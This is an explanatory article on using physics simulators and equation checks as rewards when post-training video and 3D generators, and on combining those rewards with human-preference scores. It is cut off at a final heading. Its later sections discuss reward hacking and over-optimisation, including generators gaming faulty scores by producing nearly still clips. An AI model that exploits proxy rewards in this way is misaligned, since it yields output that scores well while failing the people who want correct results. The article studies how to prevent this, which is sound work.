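# Physics simulators as a check on aesthetic preference in training video and 3D generators

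## How video and 3D generators are trained, and what a physics reward is

A video generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description or a still picture into a short clip. A 3D generator turns the same kind of input into a solid shape. Both can produce results that look right but are physically wrong. For *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) filmed 361 clips of an object hanging from an invisible wire and then dropping. They gave the first frame of each clip to eight video generators, including OpenAI's Sora and Runway's Gen3, to continue. The generated frames were realistic, but in many of the clips the object stayed where it was in midair, and in some it rose. For *DSO*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave two leading 3D generators pictures of objects that stand up, taken from the generators' own training data. About 30% of the shapes from TRELLIS and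 15% of those from Hunyuan3D-2.0 could not stand.

Generators have improved since. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of *Sora 2* that in earlier models a missed basketball shot might "spontaneously teleport to the hoop", whereas in Sora 2 the ball rebounds off the backboard. The problem remains, however. In April 2026 ByteDance's generator led both video rankings on Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous clips and vote for one. Yet *Seedance 2.0* (2026) still listed "motion plausibility in edge cases" among the generator's weaknesses. ByteDance had also asked evaluators to tell the generator's clips from real footage, and it used the results in what it calls aesthetic tuning.

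Tuning a generator to please people means training it to raise a preference reward, which is a score from human raters or from a model trained to predict their choices. If raters overlook a floating ball, or forgive it because the light is beautiful, this tuning does nothing to correct the error. Researchers have also begun to train generators on physics rewards, which score how well an output obeys physical law. Whether a physics reward can correct errors that preference tuning leaves in place depends on how each score is produced and how training uses it.

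### From noise to a clip

Most current video generators, and many 3D ones, use diffusion or flow matching. In diffusion, developers add random noise to a real example in small steps and train a neural network to remove it. Flow matching also trains a network to turn noise into an example, but along a straighter path. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the dominant choice in recent image and video models.

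Let x₀ stand for a real clip and x₁ for pure noise of the same size. Training mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

At t = 0.25 the mixture is three parts clip to one part noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the text description, and predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, the direction from the clip towards the noise. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted velocity and the true one. To make something new, the program starts from fresh noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted velocity until it reaches t = 0. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 such steps by default.

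Video generators work on a compressed code rather than on pixels. In their survey *Video Generation Models*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain that an encoder shrinks the clip in both space and time, a transformer removes the noise from the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result back into frames. The compression makes generation computationally practical, but it also makes fine details of timing harder for later training to affect. TRELLIS builds shapes in a comparable way, with one flow-matching network for the coarse geometry and another for the detail.

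The squared error has no term for mass, force or contact. A generator learns to make things fall only because things fall in its training clips. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, a survey by Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), attributes motion and structural errors to this mismatch between what training optimises and what people want. Li, Gu and colleagues add that generators often favour static scenes or very small movements immediately after this training, since a clip with little motion has few chances to show visible errors.

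### Post-training

Post-training adjusts the finished network so that its outputs score higher on some reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, write the aim as

maximise: average reward − β · KL(tuned generator ‖ original generator).

KL is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The penalty is needed because a reward rarely covers everything that matters. *DSO* points out that a 3D generator could earn a perfect score for stability by turning every object into a cube. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues tuned an image generator on a preference reward without the KL penalty and found that image quality held up but variety collapsed. With a suitable penalty, they reached the same reward and kept the variety, though training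 took longer.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each output against others made from the same prompt. The generator produces a group of clips, each clip i receives a reward rᵢ, and the method converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four clips of a dropped ball earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the denoising steps behind the two better clips more probable and those behind the two worse ones less probable, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. Because the advantages depend only on differences within the group, rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 would give the same four values.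 GRPO can therefore work with a reward on any scale, but it also magnifies small differences, even meaningless ones. With two rewards, the developer must also decide how much weight to give each.

Flow matching has to be modified for GRPO because an ordinary flow-matching generator always produces the same clip from the same starting noise, and reinforcement learning depends on trying alternatives. *Flow-GRPO* adds a little fresh noise at every step and corrects the velocity so that the overall distribution of outputs doesn't change. With these changes, the KL penalty becomes the squared difference between the velocities that the tuned and original networks predict, multiplied by a factor that depends on t and the amount of added noise.

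Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the score. It trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and minimises

−log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ] ),

where p is the probability under the tuned generator, p₀ the probability under the original, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the tuned generator comes to favour the better output more than the original did, and the comparison with p₀ does the work of the KL penalty. Diffusion and flow-matching models give no exact probability for a finished clip, so researchers substitute prediction errors. The tuned network should predict the velocity for the better clip more accurately than the original network does, and for the worse clip less accurately. The details affect how safe the procedure is. In *Improving Video Generation with Human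 Feedback*, Liu and colleagues found that the version of β which follows from the derivation, and which shrinks as t approaches 1, led to exploits and visual artefacts. An exploit is an output or habit that raises the reward without the quality it was meant to measure. A constant β worked better.

DPO can use preference pairs from any source. A person can pick the better of two clips, or a program can measure which of two shapes stays upright. If a score is differentiable with respect to the generator's output, it can be used more directly, by passing its gradient back to the generator's weights. *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a physics penalty.

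### How a preference reward model learns

Human raters are too slow to score every clip during training, so developers train a model to score clips in their place. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* used 16,000 prompts and 12 video generators to produce 108,000 clips, then matched clips made from the same prompt to form 182,000 pairs. Professional annotators compared the clips in each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and match to the text, recording a winner or a tie for each.

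The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn such choices into scores. It gives each clip a score r and sets the probability that people prefer A to B at σ(r(A) − r(B)). A clip that leads by one point therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The same annotators had also graded single clips from 1 to 5, and the model trained on pairs was more accurate than the one trained on grades at every dataset size. People can often tell which of two clips is better even when they would give both the same grade.

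Two changes in that work deal with false signals. The plain Bradley–Terry model gave clearly different scores to the two clips in many pairs that annotators had called ties, so the team replaced it with a version that includes ties. This version is set so that two clips with equal scores tie two times out of three. One clip could also receive different visual-quality scores when paired with different prompts, so the team rearranged the network's input to make the visual and motion scores depend on the video alone.

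This procedure never measures a speed or a force. "Motion quality" means whatever the annotators took it to mean, and the model can penalise a physical error only to the extent that they noticed it and objected to it. *Video Generation Models* reports that annotators are biased towards slow-motion clips without visible defects when the two clips differ greatly in how much they move. *PhyMotion* (2026) reports an error by the reward model itself, which it calls VideoAlign. The model gave a clip of a flying kick a high normalised score of 1.21, although a three-dimensional reconstruction of the kicker showed the body losing its support in an implausible way towards the end.

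### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator is a program that computes how objects move, given their shapes and masses, the forces on them and the contacts between them. Rigid-body simulators, a common kind, treat every object as a solid that can move and rotate but not bend. They advance time in short steps, often a few thousandths of a second long.

At the start of each step, the simulator has the position, orientation, velocity and spin of each body. It adds up the forces that don't depend on contact, such as gravity and any motors at the joints. It then finds pairs of shapes that touch or overlap and solves for the forces that stop the bodies from sinking into one another. It also calculates friction, a force along the surfaces whose upper limit grows with how hard they press together. The simulator divides the total force on each body by its mass to get its acceleration,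 and uses torque and moment of inertia in the same way for rotation. It multiplies the acceleration by the length of the step to get the change in velocity, then multiplies the new velocity by the length of the step to get the change in position.

In the first step of a simulation with steps of 0.002 seconds, a ball dropped from rest reaches a speed of about 0.02 metres per second and falls 0.04 millimetres. After 500 steps, or one second, the simulated ball has fallen 4.915 metres, while the exact answer is 4.905. Shorter steps reduce this error, but contact and friction cause larger errors that shorter steps do not always fix.

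The calculation needs a full description of the scene: the shape of each body, its mass and how that mass is distributed, the friction of its surfaces, the limits of any joints, and the starting positions and velocities. Many simulators can also run the calculation in reverse, called inverse dynamics, to work out the forces a given motion would have required.

### Running a simulator on the output

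A 3D generator's output is almost ready for a simulator because it is already a shape. In *DSO*, Li and colleagues decode each object into a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and stand it upright on flat ground in MuJoCo, a widely used simulator. They let it settle and measure only its final tilt, counting the object as stable if the tilt is below 20 degrees. The test assumes an upright starting pose, a level floor, and values for mass and friction, which someone must assign because the mesh doesn't contain them.

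The resulting label is either yes or no. An object that almost balances gets the same label as one that falls flat, so the label provides no useful gradient for ordinary gradient methods. Decoding and simulating every object during reinforcement learning would also be very slow. The team therefore simulated 312,000 generated objects in advance and trained on the stored labels, with DPO as one of their methods.

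A video is a grid of colours that changes over time, with no record of mass, depth, scale or the hidden sides of objects. A ball one metre from the camera that drops ten centimetres moves the same distance in the image as a ball ten metres away that drops one metre. *PhySimCode* (2026) treats recovering laws, parameters and working simulation code from video as an inverse problem, in which a model must infer the physical process behind the images. Before a simulator can check a clip, another program has to convert it into positions or bodies, and any error in that conversion affects the reward as if it were an error in the clip.

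*PhyMotion* does this for people. Software estimates the pose of a standard 3D body model in each frame and transfers the motion to a humanoid in MuJoCo with set masses, inertia, joint limits and contact geometry. Inverse dynamics then gives the joint torques and ground forces. The reward is the average of three scores. The first covers the body's own movement, including joints bent past their limits and limbs that pass through each other. The second covers contact with the ground, including sliding feet and bodies that hang in the air without following the arc of a jump. The third covers the size of the forces and the effort the motion would require. The method assumes that the pose estimate is accurate and that the person on screen is built much like the humanoid.

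The simulator can also run forwards. *FlowHMR* (2026), which captures human motion from real video, has a simulated humanoid try to follow each motion the generator produces, and rewards the generator based on how closely the humanoid follows it. A motion that breaks the simulation gets a reward of zero. This reward alone could favour motions that are easy to perform but unlike the video, so *FlowHMR* adds another for agreement with the true motion.

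### Equation residuals

Some motions obey an equation simple enough to check without a simulator. The equation residual is the amount by which measured motion departs from it. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le and colleagues treat objects that fall, fly through the air or slide on a ramp, all of which move with constant acceleration. Under constant acceleration the velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next, so that

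vₜ₊₁ − 2vₜ + vₜ₋₁ = 0.

The velocity comes from optical flow, a separate network's estimate of how far each part of the image shifts between two frames. If an object moves 2, 4 and then 6 pixels per frame, the expression gives 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. If it moves 2, 4 and then 4, the expression gives 4 − 8 + 2 = −2, and the penalty is the square of that, 4.

The method needs no 3D reconstruction, but it assumes that the camera is fixed, the background is still, gravity points down the image, the object stays at roughly the same distance from the lens, and the forces on the object do not change. A bounce violates the last assumption. The equation is also weaker than the law of gravity because it does not include gravity's strength, so a ball that hangs motionless has a residual of exactly zero. Le and colleagues add another term that compares the visual features of the generated clip with those of a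 simulated one, partly to rule out degenerate solutions such as making the object vanish so that it does not move.

### Reference trajectories

A reference trajectory is a simulated or filmed motion that the generated motion is compared with. Errors such as a floating ball are easier to detect when there is a recording of the same ball falling. In *PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the generator receives the first five frames of a video and produces the rest. A person marks the object's centre in the opening frame. A segmentation program, SAM 2, then outlines the object in every frame of both the real and generated clips, and the average position of the outlined pixels is taken as the object's location. The reward is the negative of the average distance between the object's real and generated paths, with extra weight on the frames around a collision.

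The justification is that rigid motion is deterministic, so the starting position and velocity fix everything that follows. This justification holds only if the generator has enough information to determine both. A single picture shows no velocity, so *PISA Experiments* had to assume that each object begins at rest, that only gravity acts on it during the fall, and that the camera does not move. Outside such controlled scenes, many continuations may obey the laws of physics, but the recording contains only one. *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards agreement with a single real continuation, acknowledges that a different but plausible motion can therefore score lower.

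### Learned judges

The remaining option is to show the clip to a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in words, and use its answer as the score. Developers have to choose which frames to show but don't have to measure anything first, so this method can score melting, pouring and tearing, for which nobody has a convenient equation. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes training with six reward models, including one for physical plausibility. A fine-tuned vision-language model writes out its reasons and a grade, which the developers convert to a number between 0 and 1.

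This approach assumes that the judge can detect the error. Le and colleagues argue that neither people nor vision-language models can gauge precisely how well a clip respects a physical constraint unless the violation is gross. Results from Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhyMetric*, suggest that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question. They wrote eight yes-or-no questions for each of 1,115 scenes, such as whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato comes apart after the cut, and gave the judge a short account of what should happen. When they replaced these with one general question about plausibility, the accuracy of all three judges they tried dropped to chance, even on answers given with high confidence. GRPO would not reveal this problem, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the advantages from random grades as large as those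 from a sound measurement.

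## Theory: combining a physics reward with a preference reward

GRPO and DPO both train on a single judgement of which clip is better, so a developer who cares about both looks and physics has to combine the preference score and the physics score. The developer can add them, require a minimum physics score, or count the preference score only for clips that pass the physics check. The winning clip can differ between these rules, even with the same scores. In the formulas below, pref(x) is the preference reward of clip x and phys(x) is its physics reward, both from 0 to 1.

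### Weighted sums

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

r(x) = (1 − w)·pref(x) + w·phys(x), with w between 0 and 1.

Suppose a generator makes four clips of a ball rolling off a table.

| Clip | Preference | Physics | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pretty, but the ball floats | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| B: plain and correct | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
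| C: pretty, but the ball hardly moves | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.83 | 0.875 |
| D: poor in both respects | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Leaving C aside for now, the total is 0.9 − 0.7w for A and 0.6 + 0.3w for B, so the two are equal at w = 0.3. Training favours the floating ball (A) below that weight and the falling ball (B) above it. D never has the highest total, whatever the weight.

A and B form the Pareto front of these three clips, the set of results in which one reward cannot rise without the other falling. D is not on the front because B scores higher on both rewards. Changing w can change which of A and B is chosen, but no value of w removes the conflict between the rewards. Li and colleagues' survey of video post-training lists motion realism, temporal coherence and physical plausibility among the goals that can conflict.

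A weighted sum can also miss parts of the front. Suppose clip E scores 0.72 for preference and 0.5 for physics. Neither A nor B beats it on both scores, so it belongs to the front, yet at every weight either A or B has a higher total. Choosing the most attractive clip with a physics score of at least 0.4 would select E.

In C, the ball sits almost still at the edge of the table. The physics check looks for implausible acceleration and finds almost none, so it mistakenly gives C a score of 0.95. With C back in the comparison, its total of 0.8 + 0.15w overtakes A once w passes about 0.12 and stays ahead of B up to w = 1. C also wins with a physics floor of 0.85, because it passes and is more attractive than B. Raising the weight or the floor only increases the effect of the faulty score.

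A separate motion requirement helps: if the ball must travel some minimum distance, C fails and B wins again. The requirement has to depend on the prompt, since a ball resting on a table should stay still. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *SHIFT* with a measure of how pixel brightness moves along the optical flow. Minimising the residual directly produced blurry, static motion, so they instead trained a network to recognise the pattern of residuals in real video.

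### The effect of the KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, training rarely chooses one clip outright but shifts probability towards clips with higher rewards. For a penalty of strength β, the best possible generator is

p\*(x) = p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where p₀(x) is the probability of clip x under the original generator and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the training objective as β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p\*). Only the last term depends on the tuned generator p, and it vanishes when p equals p\*.

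Suppose the original generator makes A, B and D equally often, and β is 0.1. With preference as the only reward, the three probabilities grow by factors of e⁹, e⁶ and e³. After rescaling, A makes up 95% of the output and B about 5%. With a weighted sum at w = 0.5, B makes up 87% and A 12%. If the original generator also makes C equally often, C makes up 75% of the output and B drops to 22%.

Adding the rewards inside the exponential multiplies their exponentials, so a high preference reward can make up for a low physics reward. This is why the floating ball does not disappear entirely.

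### A physics floor with a Lagrange multiplier

Choosing w by hand is awkward because the number has no direct physical meaning. A developer may find it easier to state a minimum, c, for the average physics score:

maximise: average pref − β·KL(p ‖ p₀), subject to: average phys ≥ c.

The standard method adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on falling short:

L(p, λ) = average of [ pref(x) + λ·(phys(x) − c) ] − β·KL(p ‖ p₀).

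Training alternates between improving the generator at the current λ and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(c − average phys)),

where η is a step size. If the average physics score is below the floor, λ rises. If it is above, λ falls, though never below zero.

For a fixed λ, the best generator has probabilities proportional to p₀(x)·exp((pref(x) + λ·phys(x))/β). This is the optimum for a weighted sum of the two rewards, with the weight λ set automatically by the update. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the same fact to show that, for language models, a constrained problem reduces to an unconstrained one at the right λ. The result requires that some available generator strictly exceeds the physics floor. If none can reach it, λ keeps increasing and the preference reward gradually loses its influence.

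For the earlier clips A, B and D, with β = 0.1, a floor of 0.85 and η = 0.5, the generator mostly produces floating balls at λ = 0, and the average physics score is 0.23. If the generator reaches its optimum after every update, λ rises to 0.31, then 0.53, then 0.62, and settles near 0.80. A small increase in λ raises the average physics score by that increase times the variance of the physics scores, divided by β, so when all the clips have similar physics scores, even a large λ changes the average little.

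A floor also gives the model less incentive to exploit errors in the physics check than a fixed weight does. With a fixed weight, raising a clip's physics score from 0.90 to 0.95 still earns more reward, whether the improvement is real or an error. With a floor, λ stops rising once the average score reaches the floor. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) recounts that Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used the multiplier to enforce an upper limit instead. They looked for the reward level beyond which scores on a trusted evaluation began to fall, and trained the model only up to that level.

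### A floor on the average and a floor on each clip

At λ = 0.80 the average physics score exactly meets the floor, but about one clip in 14 shows a floating ball: thirteen clips at 0.9 and one at 0.2 average 0.85. The mixture is also slightly more attractive than B alone, so optimisation favours keeping the bad clip. A floor that applies to each clip excludes A, because the good scores of other clips cannot make up for its 0.2.

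*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) describes problems in which this kind of mixing is desirable. In a crowded wireless network, there may be no single power allocation that serves every user, but alternating between allocations can give each user enough on average. Mixing doesn't help in the same way with falling balls, because a viewer who sees one float gains nothing from the thirteen that fell correctly. A developer who wants to keep the multiplier can apply it to the share of clips that fail, for example by requiring that no more than 1% score below 0.85. This still allows some bad clips, but the number allowed no longer depends on how good the others are.

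Several recent methods build multipliers and constraints into diffusion models. In work from 2024 and 2025, Khalafi and colleagues alternated between updating λ and retraining the network, so λ is fixed once training ends. Hadou and colleagues instead update λ during sampling. At each denoising step, their program estimates the finished outputs, measures the average constraint violation over a batch, and adjusts λ before the next step. A single network handles all values of λ. On wireless power allocation, their method matched a strengthened version of the retraining method with less than a tenth of the outer training iterations.

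Diffusion models can also make the plain multiplier unstable. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) studies diffusion models that choose actions in control tasks. It attributes the instability to a highly uneven reward landscape, which gives the denoising steps inconsistent directions. An augmented Lagrangian smooths the landscape locally without changing the best solution. *Integration Matters* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune a trained denoiser through its whole sampling run, so that outputs satisfy constraints more often while staying close to the learned distribution.

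Hadou and colleagues tested their method on a mixture of Gaussians, wireless networks and investment portfolios, where a formula gives the violation directly. Video would probably be harder, because a half-denoised clip is blurred, and a program that has to track a ball in it may return a poor measurement just when one is needed to set λ.

### Gates

A gate counts the preference reward only for clips that pass the physics check:

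r(x) = pref(x) if phys(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

With t = 0.85, clips A and D score 0, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.8. A clip that fails the check scores 0 however beautiful it is, but C passes, so it still wins.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares gating a reward with changing its weight in language model training. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses ran over the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their own training method, accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

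Lighting and colour may be easier for a generator to improve than collisions, in which case a lower weight on the preference reward may reduce that reward's influence less than the size of the weight suggests. The physics reward can also be the easier one to raise, as when keeping a ball still is the easiest way to raise any score. A gate based on the physics reward would then mostly reward stillness.

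Under a KL penalty, a gate makes failing clips rarer but does not eliminate them. With β = 0.1 and clips A, B and D equally common at the start, A would still make up about 0.25% of the output. Only a program that discards failing clips after generation can remove them completely. A gate also leaves GRPO with no reward differences to learn from when every clip in a group fails, because all the rewards are then zero. Early in training, when correct clips are rare, a developer may need to reward partial progress in physics as well.

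### When one reward has a larger spread

The weights a developer writes down may not be the weights that training uses. If GRPO normalises only after adding two weighted rewards, the resulting advantage is

A = (w₁σ₁A₁ + w₂σ₂A₂) / σ,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group, A₁ and A₂ are the advantages each reward would give alone, and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. The effective weight of a reward is therefore its stated weight times its spread. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, gives this as the reason that a high-variance reward can dominate.

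Suppose the preference model scores clips from 0 to 10, the physics check keeps its scale of 0 to 1, and the developer adds the two scores. Clips A, B and D then total 9.2, 6.9 and 3.3, which gives advantages of 1.13, 0.18 and −1.30. These are close to the 1.22, 0 and −1.22 that preference alone would give, so the physics reward has almost no influence. If the developer normalises each reward separately before adding them, the results are 0.36 for A, 1.40 for B and −1.76 for D, so B, the correct clip, ranks first.

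Liu and colleagues propose this method in *GDPO* (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization). After adding the separate advantages, they normalise once more across the whole batch so that the size of the update does not grow with the number of rewards. The method also preserves distinctions that ordinary GRPO loses. For example, if two outputs are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards and one output fails both, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other output passes one test or both. With separate normalisation, passing both counts for twice as much as passing one.

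In *GDPO*'s tool-use experiment, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters had to call the right software tools and format its answer correctly. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with separate normalisation, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. A simpler remedy, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, produced no correctly formatted answers. *APE* (2026) uses separate normalisation for a model that rewrites prompts for image generators.

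Normalising each reward separately within a group can make tracking noise count for as much as a real difference in beauty when all the clips in the group obey physics equally well. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation across the whole batch would reduce this problem while keeping the two scales comparable. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the implementation of *Flow-GRPO* already uses the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than of each group.

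### When a proxy reward can be gamed

Even a well-balanced combination is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy can go wrong. They compare policies, meaning rules that assign probabilities to actions; for present purposes, a policy is a generator. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies p and p′ such that

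average proxy(p) > average proxy(p′), but average true(p) < average true(p′).

The paper's simplest example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom, and ignoring the kitchen, is safe by this definition because no plan that scores higher on those two rooms can be worse for the house as a whole. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

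Their main theorem covers any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction. On such a set, a proxy that is not constant can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Ranking individual clips correctly is not enough. Suppose three clips have true values of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.2 and 0, which is the correct order. A generator that always makes the middle clip has a true average of 0.9 and a proxy average of 0.2. One that makes the best and worst clips equally often averages 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true average is lower.

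The theorem applies only approximately to video generators, because it assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and a real network cannot adjust every probability independently. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, because the definition counts any reversed pair of policies, including pairs that training would never encounter.

They proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the choice is limited to a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by excluding a special case in which all the policies lie along a single line. A developer choosing among five finished generators has a finite set, so the theorem implies that some such proxy exists for those five, but a particular physics check may not be one.

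*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory from wrong rewards to wrong simulators. Two models of how the world responds to actions are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When policies may change over time without restriction, the paper proves that every pair of models is exploitable unless both rank all policies identically or one ranks all policies equally. Even on finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe reward do not guarantee a safe simulator. However, the paper derives a horizon within which an agent can keep exploitation within a chosen tolerance. This is a reason to prefer short simulations when a physics reward comes from simulating a generated motion step by step.

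Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a developer would call failure. Their definition, which appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour. The proxy counts as hacked only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the original policy. By that standard, a physics reward that improves a generator less than it could have has not been hacked, even though the result is disappointing.

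### How far optimisation can go

Experiments can partly show how much a model can be trained on a proxy reward before the true reward starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in GPT-3-style language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and then optimised against those proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and later fell.

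Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and let a and b be constants that depend on the proxy. The true gain followed

R = d·(a − b·d) when picking the best of n outputs, and
R = d·(a − b·log d) with reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Beyond the peak, further training makes the model worse even though its measured reward keeps improving. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave higher true scores. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the true score at a given distance, although the team warned that this finding could depend on their training settings.

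DPO shows the same overoptimization pattern, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward, and gets half the error of a quadratic fit.

The role of data became clearer in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true quality of outputs as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. If K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and q the fraction of outputs relevant to a given prompt, the true gain can be at most

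s·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } ).

The best of N draws from a bell curve lies about s·√(2·log N) above the average, and a budget of K allows about as much selection as choosing from eᴷ draws. The comparisons also set a limit, because they give no information about outputs that nobody compared. With q = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over this range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The square root of log M fitted the best true scores far better than M or its square root did, though log M did about as well for the smallest proxy.

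Collecting more of the same votes therefore yields only slow improvement, and letting the KL budget outgrow the data risks over-optimisation. A physics reward can add information from outside the votes, but how much it helps depends on where its errors occur.

### When the second reward restrains the first

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality, with variance V, and independent noise, with variance E, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that, on average, only a fraction V/(V + E) of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. Averaging two such scores, whose errors have correlation ρ, changes the noise variance to E·(1 + ρ)/2. If V and E are equal, the fraction is 0.5 with one score and 0.67 with two whose errors are uncorrelated, but only 0.53 if the correlation is 0.8. This kind of noise would slow gains in quality without reversing them, so the declines that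 Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as large errors on particular outputs.

In experiments, averaging several preference models did not remove the errors they shared. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models resisted over-optimisation better than single ones, and that groups with different pretraining runs did better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits remained because all the models made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which combining rewards removes independent errors but leaves shared ones.

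Image generation offers a closer parallel to a physics check. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro-1B on a preference model together with an object detector. The two rewards measure very different things, yet the images still contained duplicated limbs and distorted rackets. On 202 pairs of one sound and one defective image, the preference model scored the sound image higher 53% of the time, and the detector gave both images the same score 71% of the time. A reward designed to spot these defects identified the sound image in 80% of pairs. Adding it to training raised the realism score from 0.48 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

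The added reward helped because it responded to defects that the other two missed; different subject matter alone was not enough. A physics simulator would probably do the same for floating objects, since it calculates forces instead of imitating raters' votes. But a physics reward may share the raters' error about stillness. An equation residual and the raters' bias towards slow clips can both favour clip C, so the two rewards can reinforce each other's mistake.

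The remaining errors also have to be hard to reach by optimisation. Suppose the original generator makes C only once in a thousand clips and makes A, B and D equally often the rest of the time. With w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, tuning raises C's share to 0.9%, and B makes up 86% of the output. With the same faulty score, reducing β to 0.02, which makes the KL penalty five times weaker, raises C's share to 61%.

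Tests on ordinary clips can miss such an error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that a proxy can correlate well with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour and still be wrong by any amount in situations that policy never reaches. A developer therefore has to recheck the physics reward on clips from the tuned generator, especially the highest-scoring ones. Ye and colleagues build a version of this check into training by updating their motion reward along with the generator, using real clips as good examples and the generator's latest clips as bad ones. They also anchor the generator to real video instead of to its earlier version, which penalizes a nearly motionless ball wherever real balls move.

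## Studies of human viewers: which physical errors people notice and prefer

Preference tuning can leave a physical error in place because raters don't see it, or because they see it and like the clip anyway. Votes between two clips don't show which is the case. Suppose a clip of a floating ball looks better than a clip of a falling one, and 73% of people would choose it if they ignored the physics. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a lead of one point. If 30% of raters notice the floating and take off two points for it, the floating ball still wins 59% of the votes. If all the raters notice but take off only half a point, it wins 62%. Reward models trained on these two sets of votes would learn almost the same scores.

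A physics reward adds information when raters miss an error, but overrides their taste when they see the error and accept it. Perception experiments help distinguish these cases because they ask people directly whether a motion looks natural.

### Errors in animated collisions, jumps and throws

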